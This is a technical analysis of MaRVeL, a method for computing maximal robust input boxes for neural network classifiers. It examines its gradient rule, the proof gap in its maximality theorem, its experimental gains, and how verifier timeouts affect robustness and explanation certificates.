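| Change in width of feature 1 | +2.00 | +0.02 |

The shared slope moves both faces of feature 1 equally in the same direction, so it doesn't change the width. As long as both faces can move freely, MaRVeL's margin term only shifts an interval away from the weakest point, and the interval widens at the same rate as every other, however strongly its feature affects the margin. With the correct derivatives, the search can trade width in a sensitive feature for width in an insensitive one, which is the reason for using a box instead of a ball.

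The difference is even larger near the start, when a face can't move inward because it is already at the given input, as the left face was in the run above. The shared slope then holds back the face near the weakest point and speeds up the opposite one, so the most sensitive features can widen fastest. With the correct derivatives, the opposite face would move at the ordinary rate. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report that MaRVeL, unlike earlier methods, gives some pixels of the pictured object the widest intervals. They take this pattern as information about the network, but the shared slope may cause part of it.

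None of this makes a returned box less safe, because MaRVeL uses the slopes only to propose candidates. Errors in the slopes can change which maximal box the search approaches and how many rounds it takes, but MaRVeL would be sound even with random slopes, provided the verifier's proofs are valid.

The shared slope might also be a useful rule of thumb, because it makes the box grow away from the nearest known danger, and there may well be more room on that side. But this is a guess, since the weakest point gives no information about that side, and the slope isn't the gradient of the stated objective.

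### Kinks and ties

Danskin's theorem requires the margin to be differentiable at the weakest point, but a ReLU network's margin can have kinks where a ReLU switches phase. Madry and colleagues argue that the kinks cause no trouble in practice, because they take up no volume and a program will never land on one. That argument is much weaker for integer programming, where the solver tends to find kinks. The margin is made of linear pieces, the lowest value on each piece always occurs at a corner, and many of those corners are kinks.

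Take a single feature x between 0 and 1, with the margin

f(x) = 0.8 − x + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The margin falls to 0.3 at x = 0.5 and then rises again. Moving either face of the box [0, 1] slightly inward leaves the lowest margin at 0.3, so its derivative with respect to each face is zero. But at the kink, standard software usually treats the ReLU as inactive and reports a slope of −1. The formula with v = 0.5 then wrongly gives −0.5 for each face, and MaRVeL's rule wrongly gives −1.

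Another complication is that several points can tie for the lowest margin. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) states the theorem for a minimum, whose rate of change in any direction is the lowest of the rates at all the tied points. A step therefore raises the lowest margin only if it raises the margin at every tied point. Madry and colleagues had concluded that the slope at a single worst point is always enough to improve a network in training. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, by Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), gives a counterexample in which a step based on one optimal adversarial example increases the worst-case loss.

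MaRVeL averages over several weakest points, but with a shared slope this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the margin is f(x) = 1 + x − ReLU(3x), the given input is 0, and the box is [−0.5, 0.25]. The margin is 0.5 at both ends, with a slope of +1 on the left and −2 on the right. The average slope is −0.5, so the margin term moves both faces to the left. This raises the margin at the right end but lowers it below 0.5 at the left end, so the lowest margin in the box gets worse.

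The correct derivatives avoid this. Each end affects only the face on its own side, so the average of the two derivatives pulls both faces inward. More generally, away from kinks, the correct margin term can only pull faces inward, and shrinking a box never lowers its lowest margin. Ties between weakest points are therefore harmless for boxes if each face gets its own derivative.

An attack program would find low-margin inputs much faster than an integer program, but it can stop at an input that isn't the weakest, and the slope there may be useless. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a small example from training, where the task is to choose θ to minimize the largest value of max(θx, 0)² for x between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x = 1, but the function is also flat at x = 0. A search that stops there reports a slope of zero for θ, and training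 makes no progress. An integer program can make the same mistake if it stops after 100 seconds, but not if it runs to the end.

### Which faces to freeze

When a candidate fails, MaRVeL must exclude the counterexample from the next one. The counterexample lies beyond at least one face of the last robust box, since otherwise that box would contain it. Freezing any such face excludes it from all later boxes. If it lies beyond several faces, MaRVeL can choose which to freeze.

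Suppose a search on the two-input network has reached the robust box [0, 0.19] × [0, 0.49], and the next candidate is [0, 0.21] × [0, 0.51]. The candidate's margin is lowest at a single point, (0.21, 0.51), where it is −0.01. This point lies beyond the robust box's upper faces in both a and b. The lower faces are already frozen at zero, so the outcome depends on how the search treats the upper ones.

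| Upper faces frozen | Final box | Summed width |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | [0, 0.19] × [0, 0.49] | 0.68 |
| a only | [0, 0.19] × [0, 1] | 1.19 |
| b only | [0, 1] × [0, 0.49] | 1.49 |

Freezing both faces ends the search immediately, because every face is then frozen. The resulting box is robust but not maximal within any small tolerance, since either upper face could move to 1 if the other stayed in place. The box also fits inside the largest ball around the input, which extends almost to 0.5 in both features. A method meant to improve on balls can therefore return a region smaller than the largest ball, even with an exact verifier.

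If only one face is frozen, the search can continue to a box that is maximal up to the step size. But either choice of face excludes the counterexample equally well, and the rule gives no basis for choosing the one that leads to 1.49. The slope at the weakest point doesn't help either, because the point lies on a kink, where pulling in either face by the same small amount would raise the margin equally.

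Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe both rules in general form. For each counterexample, they list the faces that would exclude it. The permissive rule freezes a minimal hitting set, the smallest set of faces that includes at least one from every list. The restrictive rule freezes the union of the lists. If one counterexample lies beyond faces 1 and 2, another beyond face 1 only, and a third beyond faces 2 and 3, the union contains all three faces. A minimal hitting set contains only face 1 and either face 2 or face 3.

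The maximality theorem requires the hitting set, but MaRVeL used the union in the experiments. The paper explains that adversarial examples come in clusters, so a rule that removes one counterexample by freezing a single face often leaves nearby ones inside the next candidate. Each failed candidate requires another verification, and the last robust box doesn't grow in the meantime. With a one-hour limit, the less restrictive rules tested reached at most 80% of the union's average width.

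The balance factor adds to this problem. Each failure with a real counterexample freezes at least one face that was still free, so at most 2d candidates can fail in this way, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. But each failure also lowers λ₀. If MaRVeL multiplied λ₀ by 0.9 each time and stopped below 0.01, for example, the search would end after 44 reductions. A rule that froze one face per failure might then leave most faces free.

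The clusters also explain why MaRVeL freezes a face at its position in the last robust box. In the example, that means returning a to 0.19, which clears the whole failing rectangle and gives up at most one small step. Freezing a just inside the counterexample, such as at 0.209, and leaving b free would give up less room, but (0.209, 0.51) is also a counterexample, so the next candidate would fail again.

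MaRVeL also freezes faces that reach the edge of the domain, and a frozen face never moves again. If the face of b reached 1 in a robust box while a was still below 0.2, MaRVeL would freeze that face and could no longer reach the larger maximal box. The choice between maximal boxes can therefore become final before any candidate has failed.

### Where the idea comes from, and another way to use counterexamples

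The method of ruling out candidates with counterexamples comes from program synthesis. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006) let a programmer leave holes in a program. One solver fills in the holes, while another looks for inputs that make the completed program fail. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) later treated this loop as one case of a broader family in which a learner can make various kinds of queries to an oracle.

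In the original loop, a counterexample rules out only the candidates that fail on it. Freezing the union rules out many more candidates. In the worked example, it excludes every box with *a* up to 0.19 and *b* beyond 0.49, although all of those boxes are robust.

A search could instead store the counterexamples and leave every face free. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande et al., 2026) does this for systems controlled by a neural network. The goal is to find a large box of states from which the system is certain to reach a target set. One of the paper's methods samples states, marks those from which the system misses the target, and uses a small integer program to find the largest box that contains no marked states. A verifier then checks this box, and the method refines it if the check fails.

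In the two-input network, the same idea would settle the choice that freezing leaves open. With (0.21, 0.51) as the only known counterexample, the largest candidate lets a go up to 1 and keeps b just below 0.51, for a summed width of about 1.51. The alternative keeps a just below 0.21 and lets b go up to 1, for a summed width of about 1.21. The search would therefore try the larger candidate first, and could still switch if later counterexamples made it the smaller one.

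The first candidate would fail, because b must stay below 0.5. If the verifier returned a weakest point, it would lie on the upper face of b, just below 0.51. Excluding it would hardly shrink the box, so it could take many rounds to bring the upper bound on b below 0.5. The same clustering led Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen to freeze the union. A verifier that returned the failing input with the lowest b would avoid the problem here, but in a network with hundreds of features it isn't obvious which counterexample to ask for.

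## What has been shown about the regions MaRVeL returns?

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen present a theorem about the boxes MaRVeL returns and experiments on thirteen small networks. According to the theorem, if four conditions hold, moving any face of a returned box outward would bring in an adversarial example. The experiments did not meet all four conditions, and the proof has a gap even when the conditions hold. The experimental results are more persuasive. MaRVeL's boxes were about five times as wide as those of earlier methods, although much of that gain came from the exact verifier rather than the search.

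### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that:

1. after each failed candidate, MaRVeL freezes a minimal hitting set, the fewest faces that together exclude every counterexample the verifier returned;
2. the steps are small;
3. the verifier is precise, so its shortcuts don't change its answers;
4. the search ends because every face is frozen.

The paper gives a proof sketch that drops the margin term, so the search maximises only the size of the box. Every free face then moves outward at every step, so a face can stop short of the edge of the domain only if MaRVeL froze it to exclude a counterexample. The counterexample is real because the verifier is precise, and the face stopped close to it because the steps are small. The hitting set is minimal, so freeing any of its faces would let the box include a counterexample again. According to the sketch, once every face is frozen, each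 face short of the edge therefore excludes a counterexample.

With the margin term restored, the search may hold a face in place or pull it inward. The sketch relies on the balance factor λ₀ to address this. λ₀ falls whenever a candidate fails or the box grows too slowly. As λ₀ falls, the size term gains weight until the search has tried to push every face outward.

A separate lemma shows that every run ends. Each failure freezes or tightens at least one face, and if the box keeps growing too slowly, λ₀ eventually drops below its threshold. The theorem doesn't cover a run that ends at the threshold, because some faces are still free at that point.

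### A gap in the proof

Freeing a face from the hitting set would let a counterexample back in at the moment MaRVeL freezes it, but this may no longer be true later. Take two inputs between 0 and 1, the given input (0, 0), and the margin

f(a, b) = 0.5 − b − min(ReLU(a − 0.5), ReLU(b − 0.5)).

The last term is zero unless both inputs exceed 0.5, so the network fails exactly when b is at least 0.5. In the only maximal box, a can take any value and b can go up to just below 0.5.

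Suppose the search maximises size alone, as in the first part of the sketch. Both upper faces move at the same speed and reach the robust box [0, 0.49] × [0, 0.49]. The next candidate extends both to 0.51. Its margin is lowest only at the corner (0.51, 0.51), which lies beyond both upper faces of the robust box. Freezing either face excludes this point, so either one alone is a minimal hitting set.

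If MaRVeL picks the face of a, it freezes that face at 0.49. The next candidate extends only b and also fails, so MaRVeL freezes the face of b at 0.49 too. The lower faces are already at the edge of the domain, so no face can still move, and MaRVeL returns [0, 0.49] × [0, 0.49]. The frozen face of b excludes the corner by itself, so the face of a could move to 1, but MaRVeL never unfreezes it. Smaller steps would only bring both faces closer to 0.5.

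In this network, the full objective would avoid the premature freeze by pushing a to 1 first. But replacing the term 0.5 − b with min(0.5 − b + ReLU(0.5 − a), 2 − 4b) makes the two slopes equal until the faces reach 0.5. The network still fails exactly when b is at least 0.5, and the same freeze can then occur under the full objective, so the four conditions do not guarantee a maximal box.

### The conditions in the experiments

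| Condition in the theorem | MaRVeL in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Freezes a minimal hitting set | Freezes every face that any returned counterexample lies beyond |
| Small steps | Small steps, but the paper gives no size |
| Precise verifier | At most 200 exactly encoded ReLUs per layer, and 100 seconds per integer program |
| Ends with every face frozen | May also end at the λ₀ threshold or after one hour |

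The first row alone means that the theorem covers none of the reported boxes.

The third condition comes closest to holding on the smallest networks. The 3 × 50 and 3 × 100 networks have two hidden layers, with 50 and 100 ReLUs per layer. Both are below the limit of 200 yes/no variables per layer, so the encoding is exact and only the time limit can make the verifier imprecise. In a convolutional network with 2,948 neurons in four layers, MaRVeL can give a yes/no variable to at most 800 neurons. It encodes the others exactly only if they are stable.

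This loss of precision affects the size of the boxes. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen varied the number of exactly encoded ReLUs from 10 to 50 per layer on the 3 × 50 network for handwritten digits (MNIST). With more ReLUs encoded exactly, the boxes were wider and the searches took longer.

On larger networks, encoding every ReLU exactly may still not satisfy the theorem's condition, because the solver also has to finish. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran a full integer program on a digit network with 500 ReLUs and a limit of 10,000 seconds, a hundred times MaRVeL's limit. The program proved 40% of the images robust for changes of up to 0.026 per pixel. Attacks had ruled out robustness for about 10%, leaving half undecided. Liao and colleagues found that, at every reasonable time limit, encoding only well-chosen ReLUs exactly settled more cases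 than encoding all of them. MaRVeL's limit of 200 exactly encoded ReLUs may therefore be a sensible compromise, even though it breaks the condition.

On the fourth condition, the paper doesn't report how many runs ended with every face frozen. Runs on the convolutional digit network took an average of 51.9 of the 60 minutes allowed, so many probably reached the time limit with some faces still free.

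### The weaker bound for freezing the union

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen offer a weaker guarantee for the rule they actually used. They argue that if the search freezes k separate groups of faces, at least k faces of the final box are maximal, one from each group. They call this bound very loose because, in practice, several faces tend to reach their limits together.

The argument fails in the previous section's freezing example, where a single counterexample at (0.21, 0.51) causes MaRVeL to freeze the upper faces of a and b as one group. The bound implies that at least one of these faces is maximal, but either could still move to 1 on its own.

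A counterexample beyond exactly one face of the last robust box proves that this face is maximal to within one step. In the 90-step run from the previous section, only the left face had such a counterexample. The evidence for the right and bottom faces comes from the plotted decision boundaries, and no such plot exists for a network with 784 inputs.

### What a completing pass would cost

MaRVeL could make its box maximal to a chosen tolerance by ending with one pass that moves each face as far outward as it can go. The pass works from any robust box, so it would repair premature freezing whatever its cause.

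Even checking each face once can take a long time. The region around an MNIST image has 1,568 faces. At 100 seconds each, the check takes up to 43.6 hours per rival class, compared with an average of 42 minutes for the whole search on the 3 × 50 network. Checking nine rivals in sequence takes up to about 16 days. For a colour image from CIFAR-10, the region has 6,144 faces, and the check takes up to 171 hours per rival. For the malware data that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also used, which has 135 features and only two classes, it takes up to 7.5 hours.

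Several shortcuts could reduce these times. MaRVeL already solves the programs for different rivals in parallel and skips rivals that DeepPoly rules out. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so their lower faces are at the edge of the domain and need no check. Attack programs could settle many of the remaining faces, because one counterexample shows that a face can't move by the tolerance. Only faces where the attack finds no counterexample would need an exact search, and there should be few of these if the box is already nearly maximal.

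The faces that can still move need more than one check, and the method of Rocha Filho and colleagues is useful here. Their program finds the smallest value of a feature beyond the face at which the network fails, while the other features may take any value in their current intervals. This replaces testing one position after another. A single program also covers all rival classes. Each rival has a yes/no variable, and at least one of these variables must be 1. Setting a variable to 1 forces its rival to score at least as high as the correct class.

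With this method, a complete explanation took about 0.15 seconds on average for datasets with four features and 1.94 seconds for one with 34. The networks had a single hidden layer as wide as the input. These times don't show that the pass would be practical for images, because an MNIST image has 23 times as many features as the 34-feature dataset and each program would have to cover a larger network.

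Elsaleh and colleagues' method of reusing ruled-out ReLU combinations might also help. These records carry over only from a larger region to a smaller one inside it, and the boxes for different faces don't contain one another. But they all lie inside the box formed by moving every face out by the tolerance. A verifier could search that larger box first and reuse its records for every face, though nobody appears to have tried this.

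Logic-based methods have a similar overhead. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* offers a final step that removes every unnecessary condition from a region's description, but says this step may add significant overhead.

### Two dimensions, where the optimum is known

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared MaRVeL with an optimum only on a synthetic dataset with two features and ten classes. The network had two hidden layers of ten ReLUs and classified over 99% of test inputs correctly. To find the optimum for each input, they located the surrounding decision boundaries by grid search, computed all maximal boxes from those boundaries, and chose the box with the largest summed width.

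Across 100 inputs, the average width of MaRVeL's boxes was 93% of the optimal average. The boxes from the two earlier gradient methods, by Liu and colleagues and by Li, Ji and colleagues, reached 26%. MaRVeL took 12.1 seconds per input, and the earlier methods took 7.8.

The missing 7% is direct evidence of a search gap. The relaxation gap should be almost zero, because all twenty ReLUs fit within the exact encoding and the solver can rarely have come near its limit of 100 seconds per program when an entire search took about twelve seconds. In the ten examples that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen plotted, MaRVeL's boxes reached the decision boundaries and could not expand on any side. The box from the 90-step run was one of these maximal boxes, yet the optimal box for the same input was 7% wider, even though the search had only four faces to place.

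The 93% is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't show how poor the worst boxes were. The optimum also depends on the grid. If the grid missed a narrow failure between its points, the supposedly optimal box was too large and MaRVeL did slightly better than 93%.

### Where the fivefold gain comes from

The larger experiments used 50 inputs for each of seven fully connected and five convolutional networks. The inputs were digits, clothing images, small colour photographs and features of PDF files that might contain malware. On the fully connected networks, the average width of MaRVeL's regions was 5.2 times that of Liu and colleagues' boxes and 5 times that of Li, Ji and colleagues'. For the second comparison, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used their own extension of Liu and colleagues' code.

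MaRVeL differs from the earlier methods in both its verifier and its search. We can separate their effects by comparing the largest balls that each verifier could prove robust, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found by binary search. The table gives average widths.

| Network | Ball, relaxation | Ball, integer program | Better earlier box | MaRVeL box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, 3 × 50 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
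| Malware, 3 × 100 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Digits, 3 × 50 | 0.024 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.196 |
| Digits, 3 × 100 | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Clothing, 3 × 50 | 0.024 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.191 |
| Clothing, 3 × 250 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 400 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.047 |

On the smaller digit network, changing only the verifier widens the ball from 0.024 to 0.073, a factor of 3.0. Letting each face move separately then widens the region to 0.196, a further factor of 2.7. On the larger digit network, the factors are 3.4 for changing the verifier and only 1.5 for letting the faces move separately. Across all seven networks, they average about 3.3 and 2.2, respectively.

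In every row, the plain ball from the integer program is wider than the better of the two earlier boxes, usually by a factor of about two. A user could therefore get much of MaRVeL's improvement from a binary search over one radius, without gradients.

The comparison also favours MaRVeL because the score is average width, which only MaRVeL maximises, and because MaRVeL ran about twenty times as long as the earlier methods. Its runs averaged 34 minutes on a server with two large processors. With the same time, the earlier methods might have narrowed their search gap by restarting from many different boxes.

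### How much the slopes and the freezing add

The factor for free shape reflects the whole search, so it doesn't show how much the slopes at the weakest points contribute. A direct test would pair the same exact verifier with a simple search, such as starting from the largest ball and pushing out one face at a time. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen don't report such a test.

The closest thing to a test of whether the slopes help is a comparison of seven starting values for λ₀, from 0.01 to 10, on the 3 × 50 digit network. At 0.01, the slopes have almost no effect on the search, and the widest boxes came from values near 1. This suggests that the slopes help, but λ₀ also affects when the search stops. A search that starts at 0.01 is much closer to the stopping threshold, so its smaller boxes may be partly due to stopping earlier.

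The evidence for freezing faces is clearer. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared MaRVeL with a version that stops at the first failed candidate. Across the twelve networks, the full version's boxes were 1.8 times as wide on average, and its runs took 34 minutes instead of 8. Much of that average comes from two networks, the convolutional digit network (4.1 times as wide) and the fully connected CIFAR-10 network (3.1 times). On the other six fully connected networks, the boxes were 8% to 30% wider.

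Another version continued after failures without freezing anything. It always used the full hour, but its final boxes were very close in size to those from stopping at the first failure. Extra time alone did little because the search kept generating candidates that failed.

On the convolutional networks, MaRVeL's boxes were compared only with balls, because Liu and colleagues' code doesn't support such networks. The boxes were on average 3.1 times as wide as the largest balls that MaRVeL's own verifier could prove. The factor ranged from 5.9 on digits to 1.2 on the deeper of the two clothing networks. On that network, the version that stops at the first failure returned boxes averaging 0.008 wide, while the balls averaged 0.009. So boxes smaller than the largest ball also occur in practice. Starting from the largest ball would prevent this, provided the search never accepted a smaller box.

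### Why the 93% does not carry over to images

No optimum is known for any of the twelve larger networks. The grid search used to find the optimum in two dimensions is infeasible for an MNIST image, because even two values per pixel would give about 10²³⁶ grid points. The number of maximal boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of features, and their sizes can differ by far more than 7%.

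The reported widths give only a very weak bound. On the 3 × 50 digit network, the average interval was 0.196 wide, and no interval can be wider than 1, so MaRVeL's boxes had at least 19.6% of the largest possible average width. The true share could be as high as 100%, but the two-dimensional result gives no reason to think it is close to that.

### Work since 2023

No one appears to have published a replication of the image experiments or a direct successor that runs the same kind of search with a newer verifier. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen look instead for the lowest confidence level at which no input in the domain can be misclassified under a given perturbation. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), also from Drachsler-Cohen's group, checks batches of balls around individual inputs rather than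 looking for maximal boxes.

Better verifiers could make a new attempt worthwhile. Liao and colleagues first solve a relaxed version of the problem, then use its solution to estimate how much each ReLU matters and choose which ones to encode exactly. Their method matched the accuracy of an earlier rule based on the network's weights, with about a sixth as many yes/no variables. MaRVeL uses a different rule from both, so the saving might be different there.

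On six hard networks, Liao and colleagues' full verifier left 8% to 15% of images undecided, compared with 20% to 58% for α,β-CROWN with a limit of 2,000 seconds. It averaged between 46 and 417 seconds per image. Even at 46 seconds per candidate box, a search could check only 78 in an hour, fewer than the 90 steps MaRVeL needed in the two-dimensional example.

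## What can be claimed when the verifier times out or makes an error?

To show that a region is maximal, a method needs a proof that the region is robust and, for every face that could still move, a counterexample that the region would include if that face moved one more step. A verifier that times out returns "unknown", which is neither a proof nor a counterexample. The search can leave the face where it is, and the certificate stays valid because it covers only what the verifier proved. But the region may not be maximal, because the face might be able to move much further while the region stays robust.

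On large networks, this can happen at every face that stops. The best evidence comes from research on robust explanations, which are a simple kind of box.

### Explanations as boxes

A set of features is a robust explanation of a classification if, when those features are fixed at their given values, varying the others by up to ε cannot change the classification. The corresponding box gives each fixed feature zero width and each free feature its full range. Because each feature is either fixed or free, maximality does not require a tolerance.

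*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) builds explanations by taking the features one at a time. It uses a verifier to check whether the classification stays the same when the current feature and all those freed so far vary together. If it does, *VERIX* frees the feature. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature stays fixed. One pass through the features is enough, as it is with faces.

Wu and colleagues call an explanation optimal if freeing any one of its features would allow a counterexample. This is the same as inclusion-maximality, and they note that it is only a local optimum. For example, the earlier 784-pixel network fails when the first pixel and at least one other both reach 0.01. For ε = 0.1, one optimal explanation fixes only the first pixel, and another fixes the other 783. On handwritten digits, VeriX fixed an average of 181 pixels when it tested the least sensitive pixels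 first, and 294 when it tested them in random order.

The optimality theorem requires a complete verifier. When Wu and colleagues replaced theirs with DeepPoly, the average explanation for a digit grew from 181 to 331 pixels. The larger explanations are still valid, but DeepPoly gives no counterexample when it fails to prove something, so some of the fixed pixels may be unnecessary. The complete verifier also had a limit of 300 seconds per query, so the theorem covers only runs in which every query finishes.

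### Invariant, counterfactual and unknown features

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, include the verifier's failures in the result. Their program, FaVeX, sorts the features into three sets:

- R, the invariants, which the verifier has proved can vary together
- C, the counterfactuals, for which the verifier has found a counterexample
- U, the unknowns, for which it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample

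The explanation consists of C and U. It is "verifier-optimal" for a particular verifier if it meets three conditions:

1. The verifier proves robustness when the features in R vary, but not when any one other feature varies as well.
2. The verifier answers "unknown" when R and U vary together.
3. For each feature in C, the verifier finds a counterexample when R, U and that feature vary together.

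With a complete verifier, U is empty. The second condition then no longer applies, and the definition is the same as VeriX's.

The third condition is the main change. A standard search keeps an unresolved feature fixed for the rest of the run, whereas FaVeX lets it vary in all later queries. This enlarges the region under test and makes counterexamples easier to find. They show that adding any feature in C to R and U together would break robustness, so if the network is robust when R and U vary, that region is maximal. But the certificate covers only R, and a counterexample that also changes an unknown feature doesn't show that R itself is maximal.

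### The definition fails on the paper's own example

De Palma and colleagues illustrate both kinds of search on a small network trained on breast-cancer data with nine features. They set ε = 0.6 and test the features in order.

| Feature | Standard search | Verifier-optimal search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | invariant | invariant |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | timeout, stays fixed | timeout, varies from now on |
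| 8 | invariant | counterexample |
| 9 | timeout, stays fixed | counterexample |

The second search ends with features 1 to 5 in R, feature 7 in U, and features 6, 8 and 9 in C. The first condition requires that the verifier cannot prove robustness when features 1 to 5 and 8 vary. But the verifier did prove robustness for those features in the standard search, after splitting two ReLUs. The result therefore isn't verifier-optimal, and the certified region is not maximal even among the regions this verifier can prove robust.

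FaVeX does not check the first condition for features it tests after the first unknown. Once U contains a feature, the program varies the unknowns along with each new feature it tests, but the first condition is about the new feature when the unknowns do not vary. The correctness proof nevertheless includes the claim that the conditions hold "by construction".

The two searches together give a better answer than either one alone. The counterexample for feature 8 lies in the region where features 1 to 5, 7 and 8 vary. This region is the standard search's final region plus feature 7, so the counterexample also resolves that search's timeout on feature 7. All three conditions hold with features 1 to 5 and 8 in R, features 6 and 7 in C, and feature 9 in U, provided the verifier can find the known counterexamples again. The certified region has gained a feature, and only feature 9 remains unresolved.

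The example also casts doubt on the ranking that De Palma and colleagues give the sets. They describe feature 7 as less important than feature 8 because only feature 8 has a counterexample. But the verifier proved that changes to features 1 to 5 and 8 alone never alter the classification, so every counterexample for feature 8 must also change feature 7, which got the lower rank because the search reached it first.

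A final pass could repair the result by testing each feature in C again without the unknowns. These tests are the standard queries that FaVeX was designed to avoid, so the repair could take much of the time it had saved.

### How FaVeX saves time

FaVeX first computes, for each feature, a lower bound on the margin when only that feature varies. It ranks the features from highest bound to lowest, because those with higher bounds are more likely to be invariant. It then uses three techniques to speed up the search.

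The first is the batch query, which tests many features at once. FaVeX starts with all of them and halves the batch whenever the proof fails. Each batch query gets a tenth of the usual time limit. When a batch of one fails, FaVeX tests the remaining features individually, because they rarely pass in groups after that.

The second technique reuses branches. Consecutive queries differ by only a feature or so, so the verifier often splits the same ReLUs again. FaVeX saves the final pieces of one search and starts the next search from them. It has to prove each piece again, because the region has grown. (Elsaleh and colleagues could reuse the proofs themselves, since their regions shrank.)

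When time runs out, the printed algorithm saves the pieces still waiting but mistakenly omits the one it has just failed to prove. A later search that started from this list would never examine the missing piece and could return a false proof. The implementation, as De Palma and colleagues describe it, avoids the problem because it never reuses the pieces of a query that timed out.

The third technique is a restricted attack. The previous query's attack has usually found an input close to misclassification. FaVeX runs 128 short gradient searches over the newly added feature and holds the rest of that input fixed.

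On small networks, these techniques cut the time per image considerably. The table shows average times in seconds over 100 images, all with the same verifier.

| ReLUs and images | One feature at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, digits | 182.6 | 65.2 | 21.2 |
| 20, traffic signs | 518.3 | 345.5 | 26.1 |
| 100, digits | 243.4 | 146.5 | 48.2 |
| 100, traffic signs | 688.2 | 476.6 | 30.5 |
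| 100, CIFAR-10 | 468.2 | 197.6 | 13.9 |

The restricted attack contributed most to the speedup. For traffic signs and 100 ReLUs, branch reuse cut the running time of binary search to 275.5 seconds, and adding the attack cut it to 55.4 seconds.

If every query finishes, all these methods must return the same explanation, because they test the features in the same order. The reported sizes are identical in all five rows except the fourth, where the averages range from 286.99 to 287.02 pixels across the versions tested, so a few queries in that row probably timed out.

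### No counterexamples on the large networks

De Palma and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify, one with about 24,600 ReLUs and one with about 230,000. Each query had a 60-second limit. The table gives averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger.

| Network and images | Search | Pixels fixed | With a counterexample | Unknown | Seconds per image |
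|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 ReLUs, digits | standard | 247.8 | 0 | 247.8 | 2,690 |
| | verifier-optimal | 254.7 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 613 |
| 24,600 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | standard | 461.0 | 0 | 461.0 | 8,984 |
| | verifier-optimal | 462.1 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 1,151 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, digits | standard | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 14,318 |
| | verifier-optimal | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | standard | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 25,487 |
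| | verifier-optimal | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 |

The standard search found no counterexample for any pixel on either network, even after seven hours per image in the slowest setting. Its regions are certified, but there is no proof that any fixed pixel had to stay fixed, and many could probably have varied. Each query adds one pixel to a region that the verifier could barely prove, and that region may be far from the nearest counterexample.

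It isn't clear that a longer time limit would have helped. An average digit on the larger network had 452 unresolved queries, which would have taken about 27,000 seconds if each had run for the full 60 seconds. The whole search took 14,318 seconds, so many of the queries must have ended early.

The verifier-optimal search found hundreds of counterexamples in a fraction of the time. For digits on the larger network, the verifier proved robustness with about 327 pixels free. The search freed another 249 without finding a counterexample, but found one when it also freed any of the remaining 207. Either the region with 577 free pixels is robust and therefore maximal, or it contains a counterexample that the search missed. These counterexamples don't show that the much smaller certified region is maximal.

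In all four settings, the standard search certified a slightly larger region, by one to seven pixels on average. The two searches make the same queries until the first unknown result, so the extra pixels are probably more cases like feature 8.

The techniques helped less on the larger networks than on the small ones. FaVeX was about 1.8 times as fast as testing one feature at a time for digits on the larger network, but only about 1.05 times as fast for CIFAR-10. Branch reuse made almost no difference, apparently because the best ReLUs to split change too much from one query to the next. Feature order still mattered, and changing only the order for the same three digits increased the average explanation size from 429 to 552 pixels.

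### What a solver knows when it runs out of time

A minimisation solver that stops early may still have proved the region robust. As in the search for the nearest failure, it keeps two bounds, this time on the lowest margin. The upper bound is the margin of the worst input found so far, and the lower bound is proved for the whole box. The solver Gurobi reports them as ObjVal and ObjBound. A positive lower bound certifies the box as robust, and a worst input with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

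A program that treats the upper bound as the minimum can issue a false certificate. Suppose the solver is checking the box [0, 0.3] × [0, 0.6] in the two-input network, whose margin is max(0.2 − a, 0.5 − b). It stops with a lower bound of −0.1 and an upper bound of 0.2, which is the margin at (0, 0.6), the worst input it has found. The program would then certify the box as robust, even though the network fails at (0.3, 0.6), where the margin is −0.1.

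MaRVeL's integer programs stop after 100 seconds, so its certificates depend on which bound the code uses after a timeout. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen define a box's robustness level as the true minimum margin over the box, and they describe the solver as returning this level and the weakest points. After a timeout, however, the margin at the best point found is only an upper bound on that minimum. The boxes are certain to be robust only if the code compares the solver's lower bound with zero. Using the margin at the best point instead would be the same error as using the distance to a known counterexample as a certified radius, and a box could then contain adversarial examples.

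The ReLUs that MaRVeL replaces with two lines can cause the opposite error, where the integer program reports a negative margin for an input that the real network classifies correctly. Running the network on that input reveals the mistake. Without this check, MaRVeL could freeze a face because of a false counterexample.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs of robustness assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so its scores depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, rounding down, adding first gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while subtracting first gives 1.

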